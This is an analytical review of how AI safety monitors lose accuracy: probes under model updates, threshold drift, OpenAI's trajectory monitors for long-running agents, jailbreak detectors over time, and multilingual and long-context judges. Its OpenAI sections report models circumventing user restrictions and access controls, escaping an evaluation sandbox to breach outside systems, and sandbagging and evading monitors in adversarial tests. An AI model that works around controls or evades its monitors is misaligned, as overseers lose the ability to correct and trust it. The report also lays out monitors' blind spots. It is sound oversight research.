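A probe can fail after an update even if the monitored model's output stays the same, because the probe's input comes from inside the model. To build one, a developer runs labelled prompts through one version of the model (a checkpoint) and records the activations at one layer, which are a few thousand numbers per prompt. A simple classifier, usually a logistic regression, learns a weight for each number. The weighted sum is the prompt's score, and the probe flags every prompt whose score reaches a threshold. After fine-tuning, the same prompt produces different numbers at that layer, but the probe keeps its old weights and threshold.

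### Twelve updates to two models

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, measured how much this matters on two small open models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Duan tested four kinds of probe for detecting harmful requests, personal information, high-stakes situations, and unsafe requests mixed with safe ones that sound unsafe. Duan calls the last task refusal-compliance, although its labels describe the request, not whether the model refused.

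Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers in fewer bits to make it cheaper to run. Three were LoRA adapters, small trained add-ons that leave the original weights unchanged. One was trained for general instruction following, one for safety and one for removing personal information. Another three were the same adapters merged into the model's weights. The twelfth, QLoRA, was a safety adapter trained on a quantized model.

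Duan trained each probe at six layers, five times per layer on different subsets of the data, for a total of 2,880 combinations. Three of the quantized versions did not exist for Gemma, so only 2,520 could be run. Duan measured AUC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen bad item higher than a randomly chosen harmless one (0.5 is guessing). Every probe started at 0.75 or better. Before the full run, Duan set two criteria for degradation: a fall in AUC of at least 0.05, and a final AUC below 0.70.

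| Update | Cases | Median change in AUC | Fell by 0.05 or more | Ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization, 8-bit and 4-bit loading | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization, weights only | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization, weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA adapter | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA adapter | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
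| QLoRA adapter | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

Fine-tuning was often harmful, while quantization was largely harmless. At any reasonable cutoff (0.03 to 0.07), quantization caused harm in less than 7% of cases, and every kind of fine-tuning did so in more than 35%. All 1,680 fine-tuning cases come from eight trained adapters, so the exact percentages are less certain than they would be with that many independent cases.

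How often the probes degraded also varied sevenfold between monitors. AUC fell by 0.05 or more in 57.1% of cases for the privacy probes, 35.9% for the harmfulness probes, 21.0% for the high-stakes probes and 7.9% for the refusal-compliance probes. The privacy probes probably looked worse because they started from a median AUC of only 0.85 and because two of the seven fine-tuning updates deliberately changed how the model handles personal information. But retraining a behaviour doesn't always break the related probe, as the refusal-compliance probes mostly survived the safety adapters.

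The updated model's activations usually still contained the information the probe needed. In 42 cases Duan trained a new probe on those activations, and it recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. Duan also repaired old probes without new labels, by running the same unlabelled prompts through the old and new models, fitting a linear map from the new activations back to the old ones, and giving the mapped activations to the old probe. In a separate test of 216 cases, 111 needed repair and this realignment fixed all of them. A probe counted as fixed if it recovered half the lost AUC, but the actual recoveries were larger. Privacy probes, for instance, returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, against 0.855 before the update.

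Duan could also partly predict the damage from facts known before the update, such as the layer, the kind of update and the geometry of the old activations. For kinds of update that were not in the predictor's data, its ranking of the losses had a correlation of 0.72 with the true ranking, compared with 0.58 for the best table of past averages. For a model that was not in its data, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.64, which did not meet Duan's own standard for success. This is unsurprising because the study had only two models, but a developer adopting a new model would be using the predictor on a model that was not in its data.

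### Collapse under simulated drift

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) report a more alarming result in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. They trained a toxicity classifier on a language model's embeddings (its final activations, scaled to length 1) of online comments. They used 10,000 comments, half of them toxic. They then disturbed the embeddings artificially, rather than updating the model, and rescaled them to length 1. In the main version they added random noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate. In other versions they shifted every embedding in one fixed direction or rotated the embeddings.

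Noise with σ below 0.01 had little effect. At σ = 0.028, AUC had fallen from between 0.85 and 0.90 to 0.50, which is chance level. The classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its errors had a confidence above 0.8. A logistic regression calculates confidence from an item's distance to the decision boundary, so noise that pushes an item far onto the wrong side can make the classifier confident in a wrong answer. A developer who tracked average confidence on unlabelled traffic would see only a modest drop.

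The paper describes the noise at σ = 0.02 as a turn of about 1 degree, but its formula gives about 31 degrees for an embedding of length 1, because noise across 896 coordinates has a length of about 0.02 × √896 = 0.60. The supposedly sudden collapse takes place between roughly 17 and 40 degrees. One degree would be about right for drift in a fixed direction, but that drift adds the same vector to every embedding, which adds the same amount to every score and leaves the ranking unchanged. Rescaling should change the ranking only slightly. Yet the paper reports near-chance AUC for all three kinds of drift at their largest size.

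*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) compared four base models with versions trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a stronger reasoning model. The angle between a prompt's activations before and after this distillation ranged from about 16 to 38 degrees, compared with about 1 degree in models trained only by reinforcement learning.

But the probes still worked on the distilled models. Tsatsos trained probes for unsafe requests on the base models and applied them unchanged to the distilled models and to the developers' own chat models. AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 on the prompts used for training and cross-checking, and by between −0.015 and +0.053 on prompts from another source. The direction separating unsafe from safe prompts had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the size of the rotation didn't predict the change in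 accuracy.

The simulated drift is about the size of a heavy update but has the wrong structure. A real update applies the same new weights to every prompt, so similar prompts tend to move together and remain separable. The simulation instead draws noise separately for each comment, which scatters similar comments. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated drift may not resemble drift from real updates. They also report that instruction tuning makes classifiers more fragile, but they compared a base model of 0.6 billion parameters with a tuned one of 4 billion, so size could explain the difference.

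### A sound ranking with a broken threshold

Tsatsos's results look more reassuring than Duan's, partly because their tests differed. Tsatsos chose the layer where the classes separated best, whereas Duan counted six fixed layers, read only the final token of each prompt and included the fragile privacy probes. But fine-tuning can damage probes for unsafe requests too. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models on a few hundred examples of refusals, and ordinary probes lost 5.1 to 9.7 points of AUC on average across layers. Probes that read the angles between each prompt and a fixed set of reference examples, recomputed on the new model, held up better.

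AUC itself is an incomplete test because it ignores the threshold. If an update raises every score by the same amount, AUC stays the same but more harmless prompts get flagged. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, found this problem in public releases of open models. They set each probe to flag 1% of harmless prompts, replaced the model with its successor and measured the false-alarm rate again. The rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 cases and fell by more than half in one. No AUC moved by more than 0.006, and Duan's criteria would have passed all 18 probes.

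False alarms increased most when the chat version of Mistral 7B replaced the base version, rising from 1.01% to 15.12% of harmless prompts. Sensitivity also rose, from 39.6% to 79.1%. If 1% of traffic is harmful, precision drops from 28% to 5%, and reviewers have eleven times as many flagged prompts to review.

A probe set up on the first version of the Mistral chat model failed in the opposite way on the next version. Sensitivity fell from 73.8% to 36.5%, but AUC fell only from 0.978 to 0.973. False alarms almost disappeared, so if 1% of traffic were harmful, the total number of flags would fall by about three quarters. This would again look like an improvement on a dashboard.

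Re-measuring the false-alarm rate after fine-tuning takes little work. Shire and Kim ran stored harmless prompts through the new model and estimated the rate from the mean and spread of the classifier's scores. Across 156 combinations of model, dataset and layer, this method caught 92% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved and cleared 90% of the others. A test based on Duan's two criteria caught 2%. Resetting the threshold on 1,000 stored harmless prompts brought the false-alarm rate back to within about 2% of its target in all nine cases of the study's first phase. The reset doesn't necessarily restore detection. In the worst Mistral case, sensitivity after the reset was 35.1%, below the original 39.6%.

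Realignment repaired the threshold less reliably. With one way of fitting the map, the false-alarm rate was still off by a factor of more than 1.5 in all 27 cases tried, and with another in 13. Those probes had kept their AUC, so the result doesn't contradict Duan's repairs, but a developer who realigns a probe still has to check how many harmless prompts it flags.

### Test after some updates, or retrain after all of them

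Duan recommends that developers revalidate probes after any fine-tuning, try realignment first, and retrain with labels only if that fails. After quantization, Duan recommends spot checks. Sahoo and colleagues recommend tying every classifier to one version of the model and retraining it with every update. Their advice differs because Duan compared real updates and found that some kinds do much less damage than others. Every disturbance that Sahoo and colleagues applied made the classifier useless, so they had no reason to distinguish between updates. Their experiments also don't show that retraining would help, and a new classifier could recover only part of what independent noise destroys.

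Retraining the probe can still make sense when it takes little work. In all eight of Tsatsos's comparisons, a probe trained on the successor beat the transferred one, by 0.006 to 0.033 in AUC. If the label describes the prompt, as it does in all of Duan's probes, it stays valid when the model changes, so the developer can run the old labelled prompts through the new model and refit the probe without collecting new labels. The developer still has to set a new threshold.

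Labels for the model's own conduct are harder to reuse, because the new model gives different answers. Duan's small check of probes that read responses found comparable or larger losses, with AUC falling by 0.082, against 0.030 for probes that read prompts. Choosing which updates to investigate saves the most human work when the labels describe the model's conduct.

The amount of training is a poor basis for that choice. Shire and Kim fine-tuned Mistral 7B with adapters, on either general instructions or safety data, for 25, 100 or 400 steps. The probe's false-alarm rate ended up more than five times as far from its target (on a logarithmic scale) after the safety training as after the general training, and the shortest runs did the most damage. They ran each setup only once, so the ratio is rough, but a developer shouldn't exempt an update because it was brief.

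The evidence favours a rule between the two, in which operators count false alarms on stored harmless prompts and measure sensitivity on stored harmful ones after every change to the weights, then retrain the classifier or collect new labels if either has changed. Shire and Kim didn't test quantization, so even quantization calls for a false-alarm count. Stored prompts can't reveal changes in traffic, such as longer inputs, so those need separate checks.

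### Monitors that read only text

Duan's failure rates don't apply to a monitor that reads only text, because it gives the same text the same score whatever happens inside the monitored model. If the monitor reads only users' prompts, an update to the model doesn't affect it as long as the users don't change. If it reads the model's answers, the update can still worsen its performance by changing what the model writes, as with the judges and newer models discussed earlier.

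This also makes the easy test for probes useless here. Stored texts will get the same scores after the update, so even a perfect result gives no information about the new model's answers. People have to label those answers afresh.

Many text classifiers work on embeddings from a separate language model, much like the toxicity classifier of Sahoo and colleagues. The one exception to their immunity is when a vendor updates that embedding model, which changes the classifier's input even though the text is identical. This is a judge change, and rescoring stored texts will detect it.

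Replacing a probe with a text classifier loses whatever the probe detects beyond the words themselves, and the size of that loss depends on the test. On prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, Tsatsos's probes reached an AUC of 0.88 to 0.93, against 0.73 for a simple classifier of character sequences. On prompts from the other source, the probes' lead ranged from 0.03 to 0.20. A modern language-model judge would presumably do better than the character-sequence classifier, so switching to one could lose even less.

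## Longer-running agents at OpenAI: when the monitor looks at the wrong unit

A monitor's accuracy also depends on how much it reads before judging. For a chatbot, the natural unit is one answer. An agent may take thousands of actions on a single task, such as running commands and editing files, so its developer must decide whether the monitor judges each action or the whole sequence (the trajectory). A unit that suits an agent working for ten minutes may not suit one working for days. OpenAI encountered this problem in 2026 with agents its own employees were using.

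### The monitor in March 2026

OpenAI's internal coding agents can reach some company systems, including the code behind some safeguards. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a judge built on GPT-5.4 Thinking, which OpenAI had by then been running on these agents for five months. After a session ended, the judge read the whole conversation, including the agent's chain of thought, tool calls and tool outputs. Within 30 minutes it classified the session by category and severity, and people reviewed the suspicious ones. Less than 0.1% of the traffic, mainly from custom or local set-ups, was not covered.

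In those five months the judge processed tens of millions of trajectories. No real conversation reached the highest severity level, which OpenAI reserves for misbehaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations, or at most about one in 10,000, reached the moderate level, and many of them were deliberate tests by OpenAI staff. People reviewed only the flagged sessions, so they could not find what the judge had missed.

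OpenAI did have one check on misses. Employees could report an agent's misbehaviour themselves, and the judge had flagged every case they reported. This is weaker evidence of high sensitivity than it would be if employees came across misbehaviour at random. They report what they notice, such as a missing file or an unexpected message, and conspicuous cases are probably easier for a judge to flag too.

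The check suggests that the monitor's sensitivity is close to 1 on cases employees would notice, though Tarre doesn't give the number of reports, and a handful would be weak evidence. The check doesn't measure sensitivity on other cases, so if employees would notice a tenth of bad sessions, overall sensitivity could be anywhere from 10% to 100%. The check also gets weaker as agents run for longer, because people watch less of what an agent does overnight.

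OpenAI said it could not yet confidently measure how much the judge missed in real traffic. The judge scored perfectly in a separate test where an agent tried to sabotage code changes, but OpenAI noted that this test was easier than real use in several respects.

Gaps in coverage also reduce sensitivity. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research later examined the system and found that about 10% of the coding traffic due for monitoring may have gone unreviewed between May and July, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report. If so, a judge that catches 90% of the bad sessions it reviews would catch only 81% of all bad sessions, or fewer if misbehaviour was more common in the unreviewed traffic.

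### A model that kept trying

OpenAI had begun limited internal use of a model designed to work alone for very long periods. The same model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture in geometry. On 20 July, in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), OpenAI reported that the model had behaved in ways the company's existing evaluations had not captured, and that it had paused access.

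When the longer-running model met a restriction, it often kept looking for a way past it, whereas earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user. In one case, its user had told it to post results only on an internal channel, but it followed the benchmark's instructions to publish and posted them on a public site. It spent about an hour getting past the restriction, so an evaluation that stopped after twenty minutes would have recorded no violation by either this model or the earlier ones.

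In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to the problem it was working on. After a control blocked its first attempt, it tried again in several steps. OpenAI uses the case to show that each step can look acceptable even when the whole sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve.

Judging single actions more accurately can't solve this. If people label every action in such a run and find each one harmless, a control that agrees with them on every action will still miss the run. Recalibrating it against more labelled actions won't help, because its judgments of actions are already right. The developer needs a monitor that reads the sequence, and human labels that apply to the sequence.

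The workaround was easy to see in the whole trajectory, because the model wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was working around the control. The March judge had flagged a similar run, in which an agent was denied access and tried several ways round the restriction before complying. Each step looked harmless on its own. But that judge read sessions only after they had ended, which is late for a run that lasts days. The blogger thezvi objects that OpenAI never explains why its earlier system caught the misbehaviour only after the fact. OpenAI also doesn't report how the March judge performed on the new model.

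### False alarms in longer runs

Judging actions one at a time also produces more false alarms as runs get longer. If a monitor wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless actions and these errors are independent, a harmless session of n actions contains at least one false alarm with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ. The table assumes that 1% of sessions are bad and that the monitor flags 90% of the bad ones.

| | 20 actions | 2,000 actions |
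|---|---|---|
| False alarms per harmless session, on average | 0.02 | 2 |
| Harmless sessions with at least one false alarm | 2.0% | 86.5% |
| Flagged sessions that are bad | 31% | 1% |

The monitor's accuracy on single harmless actions is 99.9% in both columns. With 20 actions per session, nearly a third of the flagged sessions are bad, which is workable for a review team. With 2,000, reviewers would do about as well by picking sessions at random. The developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about one action in 100,000 to bring the share of harmless sessions flagged back to 2%. A stricter threshold might achieve that, but the monitor would miss more bad behaviour, and confirming so low a rate would take hundreds of thousands of labelled actions.

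In practice, false alarms tend to cluster because an agent may repeat the same harmless command many times. Fewer sessions are affected as a result, but the average is still two false alarms per session.

Long runs can also inflate a monitor's measured sensitivity. If every step of a bad run looks as innocent as the steps of a harmless one, the monitor will still flag 86.5% of bad runs by chance. A developer who tested it only on long bad runs would report that figure as its sensitivity, even though the monitor cannot tell bad runs from harmless ones.

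### Judging the whole run

Before restoring access, OpenAI built a monitor that checks the trajectory as it develops for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm is false.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that by late October OpenAI was checking internal coding sessions at the end of each turn and whenever an agent summarised its earlier work to make room for more. It was moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes. If a check raises suspicion, a separate investigating agent can read the available history from before those summaries and reconstruct what happened.

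Repeated checks bring back some of the false-alarm problem. A 50-hour run checked every half hour gets 100 verdicts, and at a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per check, nearly 10% of harmless runs would be flagged at least once. The true share would probably be lower because successive checks cover much of the same text and so tend to produce the same errors. Either share is far below the 86.5% for 2,000 separate verdicts, provided the monitor is as accurate on long histories as on single actions.

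Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes an August version of the monitor for training and evaluation runs. Classifiers on the model's activations pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the full sequence of events. OpenAI estimated that this monitoring added 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models.

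OpenAI also built new evaluations from the failures it had seen, designed to match real use in both the mix of tasks and the length of runs. It found that a model that improved on these tests behaved more safely in production. That is the right thing to check, but OpenAI gave no numbers. Tests built from incidents cover failures that somebody has already noticed, so they may miss new ones. The blogger thezvi raises a similar complaint about the new safeguards as a whole, asking how they will catch behaviour that nobody anticipated.

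OpenAI changed the model at the same time as the monitor. It had found that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long runs, and it trained this one to remember them better. OpenAI reports no serious circumvention of safeguards in the several weeks after it restored access. The training may partly explain that result. The safeguards themselves were also presumably a main source of evidence for the report, so it might not include a serious case that they missed.

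### Replaying old failures

OpenAI tested the new monitor by rerunning the model, with the new safeguards in place, in a small set of internal environments where it had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be low-severity.

This is a sensible test of whether the repair worked on known failures, but it can't establish a detection rate for live traffic. The set was small, and even catching all of 20 serious cases would be statistically compatible with a miss rate of up to 14%. OpenAI also warns that the model doesn't always repeat the same misbehaviour, because its behaviour is partly random and the reconstructed environments are imperfect. The new monitor may therefore have faced easier or harder cases than the old one. And since OpenAI chose environments where things had gone wrong, the results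 provide little evidence about false alarms in ordinary work.

The severity ratings also need careful interpretation. One miss was a session started with looser permissions than the task required. In another, the model explored other machines without good reason and tried but failed to enter some that belonged to other employees. In a third, it issued a command that would have stopped every process it had permission to stop, but the command timed out. Whether a reviewer calls the last two minor might depend on whether they rate the outcome or the attempt. OpenAI doesn't say who made the ratings or whether a second reviewer agreed.

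OpenAI later ran a different kind of replay, using a recording of a real incident. In July, its agents had escaped their isolated environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Diario TI reports that OpenAI had no misbehaviour monitors running on those evaluations at the time. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when OpenAI ran the recording through its expanded monitoring system, the first alert came about 30 minutes after the escape and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face in the recording. Using a recording removes the randomness of the earlier test, but this was a single incident that OpenAI already knew about, and Diario TI notes that nobody outside the company has published a validation.

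A live case from September is better evidence, because the outcome wasn't known beforehand. A model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been closed, and the monitors flagged the access within 15 minutes. A person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

### Missing error rates

OpenAI's account of the July case does not give the new monitor's sensitivity, false-alarm rate or agreement with human reviewers, or the number of replayed environments. Diario TI found no detection rates in the October description of the expanded system either. Without such figures, an outsider can't tell how much the change of unit improved the monitor, or notice if its accuracy later declines.

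Indirect evidence suggests that false alarms remain a burden. OpenAI called the first version of its July safeguards deliberately conservative and has since tuned them to interrupt less. It says this didn't weaken them, but each adjustment can change the rates of both false alarms and misses, and the replay result applies only to the version tested. In October, false alarms still kept the company from paging staff around the clock for most traffic. Only alerts from frontier training could page someone at night, and paging for internal coding traffic was switched off.

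In the October system, the layer that uses the least compute consists of probes. OpenAI is still assessing whether they detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour, so it sends a random 5% of the traffic they leave unflagged to a language-model reviewer. This can reveal cases that the probes miss, but only if the reviewer catches them. Finding cases that both miss would require people to read some of the sample.

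Counting flags doesn't fill the gap. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges that these counts depend on the models' tasks and on which failures the monitors can detect, so models are harder to compare when users and tasks change. One remedy it describes is to have different models continue the same production conversations. That holds the tasks constant, but the monitor may still be better at catching one model's failures than another's.

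### Reasoning that is harder to monitor

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra is harder to monitor. It has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there.

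If the monitor were a quarter less sensitive on Astra than on Sol, the halving of flags would mean that real misbehaviour fell by only a third (ignoring false flags). OpenAI has other evidence that Astra is better behaved, including tests of whether it respects security boundaries, so the improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

The most worrying results come from adversarial tests, in which OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors. Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes evaded the internal monitors when asked to carry out certain sabotage tasks. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning. It stresses that the findings rest largely on such tests, which don't show how often Astra would evade monitors unprompted.

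The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's system card as reporting a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can use its chain of thought. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, the card bases this on OpenAI's standard evaluations and gives results with and without incentives for the model to evade monitoring. Reading the whole trajectory worked well on a model whose chain of thought stated what it was doing. When the chain of thought reveals less, the monitor has to infer the purpose of a sequence from the actions alone, and OpenAI concludes that it needs auditing methods beyond the chain of thought.

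### When to validate again

OpenAI's "Towards safety cases for frontier AI training", published on 29 September, would be a natural place for a rule on when to revalidate a monitor. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines recommend live monitoring with high recall, but cover only the reinforcement learning stage of training, not deployment. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". The article mentions no revalidation rule.

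OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) comes closer. The company now evaluates how well monitors can read a model during training and before deployment, and it requires a safety review of models and safeguards before a model moves from research to internal use, or from internal use to public release. These reviews produce at least some new evidence for each new model. A change within a stage would not necessarily trigger a review, for example if employees who had been giving an approved model ten-minute tasks began leaving it to work for a week.

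## Live traffic that changes: new misuse, new users, longer inputs and new tools

Unlike a model release, a change in traffic gives developers no obvious date for rechecking a monitor, so the monitor can lose accuracy before anyone thinks to check it. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) tracked this kind of loss in jailbreak detectors over ten months of chatbot prompts. Jailbreaks are prompts written to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse.

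### Jailbreaks over ten months

The dataset holds about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts, dated from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts came from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with a chatbot. AI companies keep their traffic private, so the researchers reconstructed the flow of jailbreaks. They took 76 texts from JailbreakChat, a website where visitors voted on which jailbreaks worked. For each day, they drew ten of these texts, using archived vote counts to favour those that were popular or quickly gaining votes. These draws make up about 3,000 of the jailbreaks. The other 900 came from dated posts on Discord, Reddit and two prompt-sharing sites.

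Only about 900 of the 2,674 distinct posts already labelled as jailbreaks met the researchers' definition, a single prompt that works with any harmful request. The researchers removed about 1,000 posts by keyword and read the rest themselves. For WildChat, they had a model answer every prompt, ran a moderation classifier over the answers, read the 1,200 prompts whose answers it flagged, and found 54 more jailbreaks. A WildChat jailbreak that didn't produce a toxic answer would have stayed labelled as harmless.

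Piet and colleagues trained a jailbreak detector on the first month of data and then left it unchanged. At a threshold that flags 0.1% of harmless prompts, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% in nine months.

They also retrained the detector every week. Each week's detector labelled the new prompts, and the researchers trained the next one on all the prompts so far, treating those labels as correct. At the same false-alarm rate, the retrained detector missed 0.3% of jailbreaks over the whole period, against 4.2% for the fixed one. Weekly retraining on true labels also gave a 0.3% miss rate, so human labels after the first month did not reduce misses any further here.

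That result depends on jailbreaks changing slowly, and the dataset probably exaggerates how slowly they do. Votes accumulate, so a popular text stays in the daily draw for months. Most of the texts also came without a harmful request, so the researchers added one from a pool that stayed the same throughout, which gives a detector something familiar to recognise even in new jailbreaks. The fixed false-alarm rate of 0.1% is also idealised, because maintaining it requires knowing which flagged prompts are harmless. A developer who has stopped collecting labels can only assume that the old threshold still gives that rate.

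### Retraining on the monitor's own verdicts

Self-labelling works as long as the detector labels nearly all of the new prompts correctly. If it starts out less accurate, retraining reinforces its mistakes. The table gives the share of jailbreaks missed at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

| Setup | Never retrained | Own verdicts | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of initial labels, weekly retraining | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
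| One week of initial labels, weekly retraining | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| One week of initial labels, retraining every two months | 2.0% | 3.7% | 0.3% |
| One month of initial labels, weekly retraining on the least certain half of the prompts | 2.0% | 2.2% | – |
| One month of initial labels, weekly retraining of the detector's final layer only | 3.6% | 4.4% | 0.1% |

The researchers ran each setup except the first only once, and the 2.0% in the top row has a margin of two percentage points, so self-labelling may not really have been worse than leaving the detector alone. It was clearly much worse than using true labels.

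Retraining on only the least certain prompts saves computing but is risky, because the detector is most likely to label those prompts wrongly. They improve a detector most when a person labels them.

A sudden change is more dangerous than a slow one. Piet and colleagues tried the detector on two kinds of automatically generated jailbreak that were absent from the dataset, and it caught 9% of one and 12% of the other. If jailbreaks like these appeared in live traffic, the detector would add seven to ten of them to its training data as harmless for every one it labelled correctly, and the next detector would learn to let them through. The researchers didn't test this, but they warn that self-labelling fails on completely new attacks.

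The researchers propose a second monitor to cover this gap. It tests whether a prompt's wording also gets a model to answer other requests that it should refuse, regardless of how the prompt looks. This monitor caught 40% and 59% of the two new kinds of jailbreak. On the main dataset it did worse than the retrained detector, catching 81.5% of jailbreaks at a false-alarm rate of 1%. It also relies on a moderation classifier to decide which answers are harmful, and that classifier could lose accuracy too. The researchers suggest that analysts review what the second monitor finds and add new kinds to the detector's training data. Humans would then again label the cases where the detector's own labels are least reliable.

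### New groups of users

New users can also change a monitor's traffic even when their intentions are no worse than those of existing users, for example when a product opens in another country. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test by AI safety institutes and other public bodies from several countries. Two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, answered up to 699 prompts on privacy, crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking in each of ten languages. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and human annotators checked its verdicts. In six of the ten languages, the judge and the annotators disagreed on more than 5% of answers.

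The models' answers differed by language. In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, the models sometimes opened with a warning but then gave partial harmful instructions. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, they avoided outright refusals, which would have been impolite. A judge checked only on blunt English refusals could plausibly misread both kinds of answer. Vij and colleagues conclude that people still need to check the judge, especially when an answer contains mixed signals. Their human labels were also imperfect, because most languages had few annotators and some annotators changed their labels when they saw the same prompt again.

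Studies often publish only a combined score for each language, so readers can't tell whether a 5% difference comes from the judge missing bad answers or rejecting good ones.

The combined scores vary a lot, even for the same language. *IndicSafeEval* (2026) compared a safety judge with native speakers and found kappas of 0.84 for Hindi and Bengali and 0.81 for Marathi. *IndicSafe* (2026) found an average of 0.63 across South Asian languages, but its judge, GPT-4o, had to choose among four labels instead of two, which probably explains some of the gap. A review, *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026), describes a 2024 study in which GPT-4 agreed very little with people on Bengali and Marathi. Language alone evidently doesn't determine how well a judge performs, so a developer has to measure each combination of judge,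 task and language.

The review lists several studies that never compared their judge with people. In *BabelSafe*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a test of safety classifiers in 13 language settings, with labels from five language models. They kept an item only if at least four of the five models agreed on its label. Human annotators then checked 80 items per language and agreed with the labels 81.6% of the time on average. A classifier can therefore score well by agreeing with the labelling models on items where people would not. Dropping the disputed items also removes many of the borderline cases that live traffic contains.

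Monitors that look up evidence can also be more error-prone in some languages than in others. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) found that an automated fact-checking system's error rates varied more with the language of the prompt than with the country the prompt was about. A likely reason is that a search in a language with little online text finds less relevant evidence.

### A level average with a failing group

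Suppose a product has 90,000 conversations in an established language and 10,000 in a new one, and 2% of the conversations in each language are bad. The monitor starts with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.98 in both languages. Then the speakers of the new language begin to write differently, and the monitor flags fewer of their conversations, both good and bad.

| | Established language | New language, before | New language, after |
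|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, flagged | 1,620 | 180 | 60 |
| Bad, missed | 180 | 20 | 140 |
| Harmless, flagged | 1,764 | 196 | 76 |
| Harmless, unflagged | 86,436 | 9,604 | 9,724 |
| Sensitivity | 90% | 90% | 30% |
| Agreement | 97.84% | 97.84% | 97.84% |

The monitor now misses 120 more bad conversations and wrongly flags 120 fewer harmless ones, so overall agreement stays at 97.84%. Agreement within the new language also stays the same, so reporting agreement separately for each group would not reveal the failure. Overall kappa falls from 0.61 to 0.60, and overall sensitivity falls from 90% to 84%. A developer might notice the drop in sensitivity but would probably take it for a mild, general decline. Only sensitivity measured within the new language shows that the monitor misses seven in ten of that language's bad conversations.

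The errors cancel out exactly only because of the numbers chosen for this example. But even if the false flags had stayed at 196, overall agreement would have dropped by only 0.12 points. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would contain about two bad ones in the new language, so a developer has to search for bad cases in each group.

*DriftGuard* (2026) found a similar pattern in Civil Comments, a public dataset of online comments. An overall measure of change in the comments stayed below its alarm threshold, while the rate of attacks on people's identity rose by 3.25 percentage points and a measure of the risk of missing toxic comments also rose. The identity measure wasn't available for a second dataset. Developers can only break results down by groups that the data identify, and chatbot traffic may not record a user's dialect or age.

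### Longer inputs

People can also start pasting much longer material into their prompts. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested how this affects monitors at Google DeepMind in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. Their probes read the activations of Gemini 2.5 Flash and flag requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained the probes on short prompts, then tested them on requests surrounded by whole code repositories. The long harmless prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), while the short attacks had fewer than 10,000.

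| Monitor | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms, short | False alarms, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.69% | 99.13% | 1.05% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, weighted average | 9.98% | 87.88% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, highest-scoring tokens | 8.35% | 0.0% | 1.88% | 43.97% |
| Attention probe, highest-scoring short window | 8.58% | 3.03% | 0.7% | 1.23% |
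| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 8.58% | 6.06% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge | 11.37% | 55.41% | 0.7% | 0.2% |

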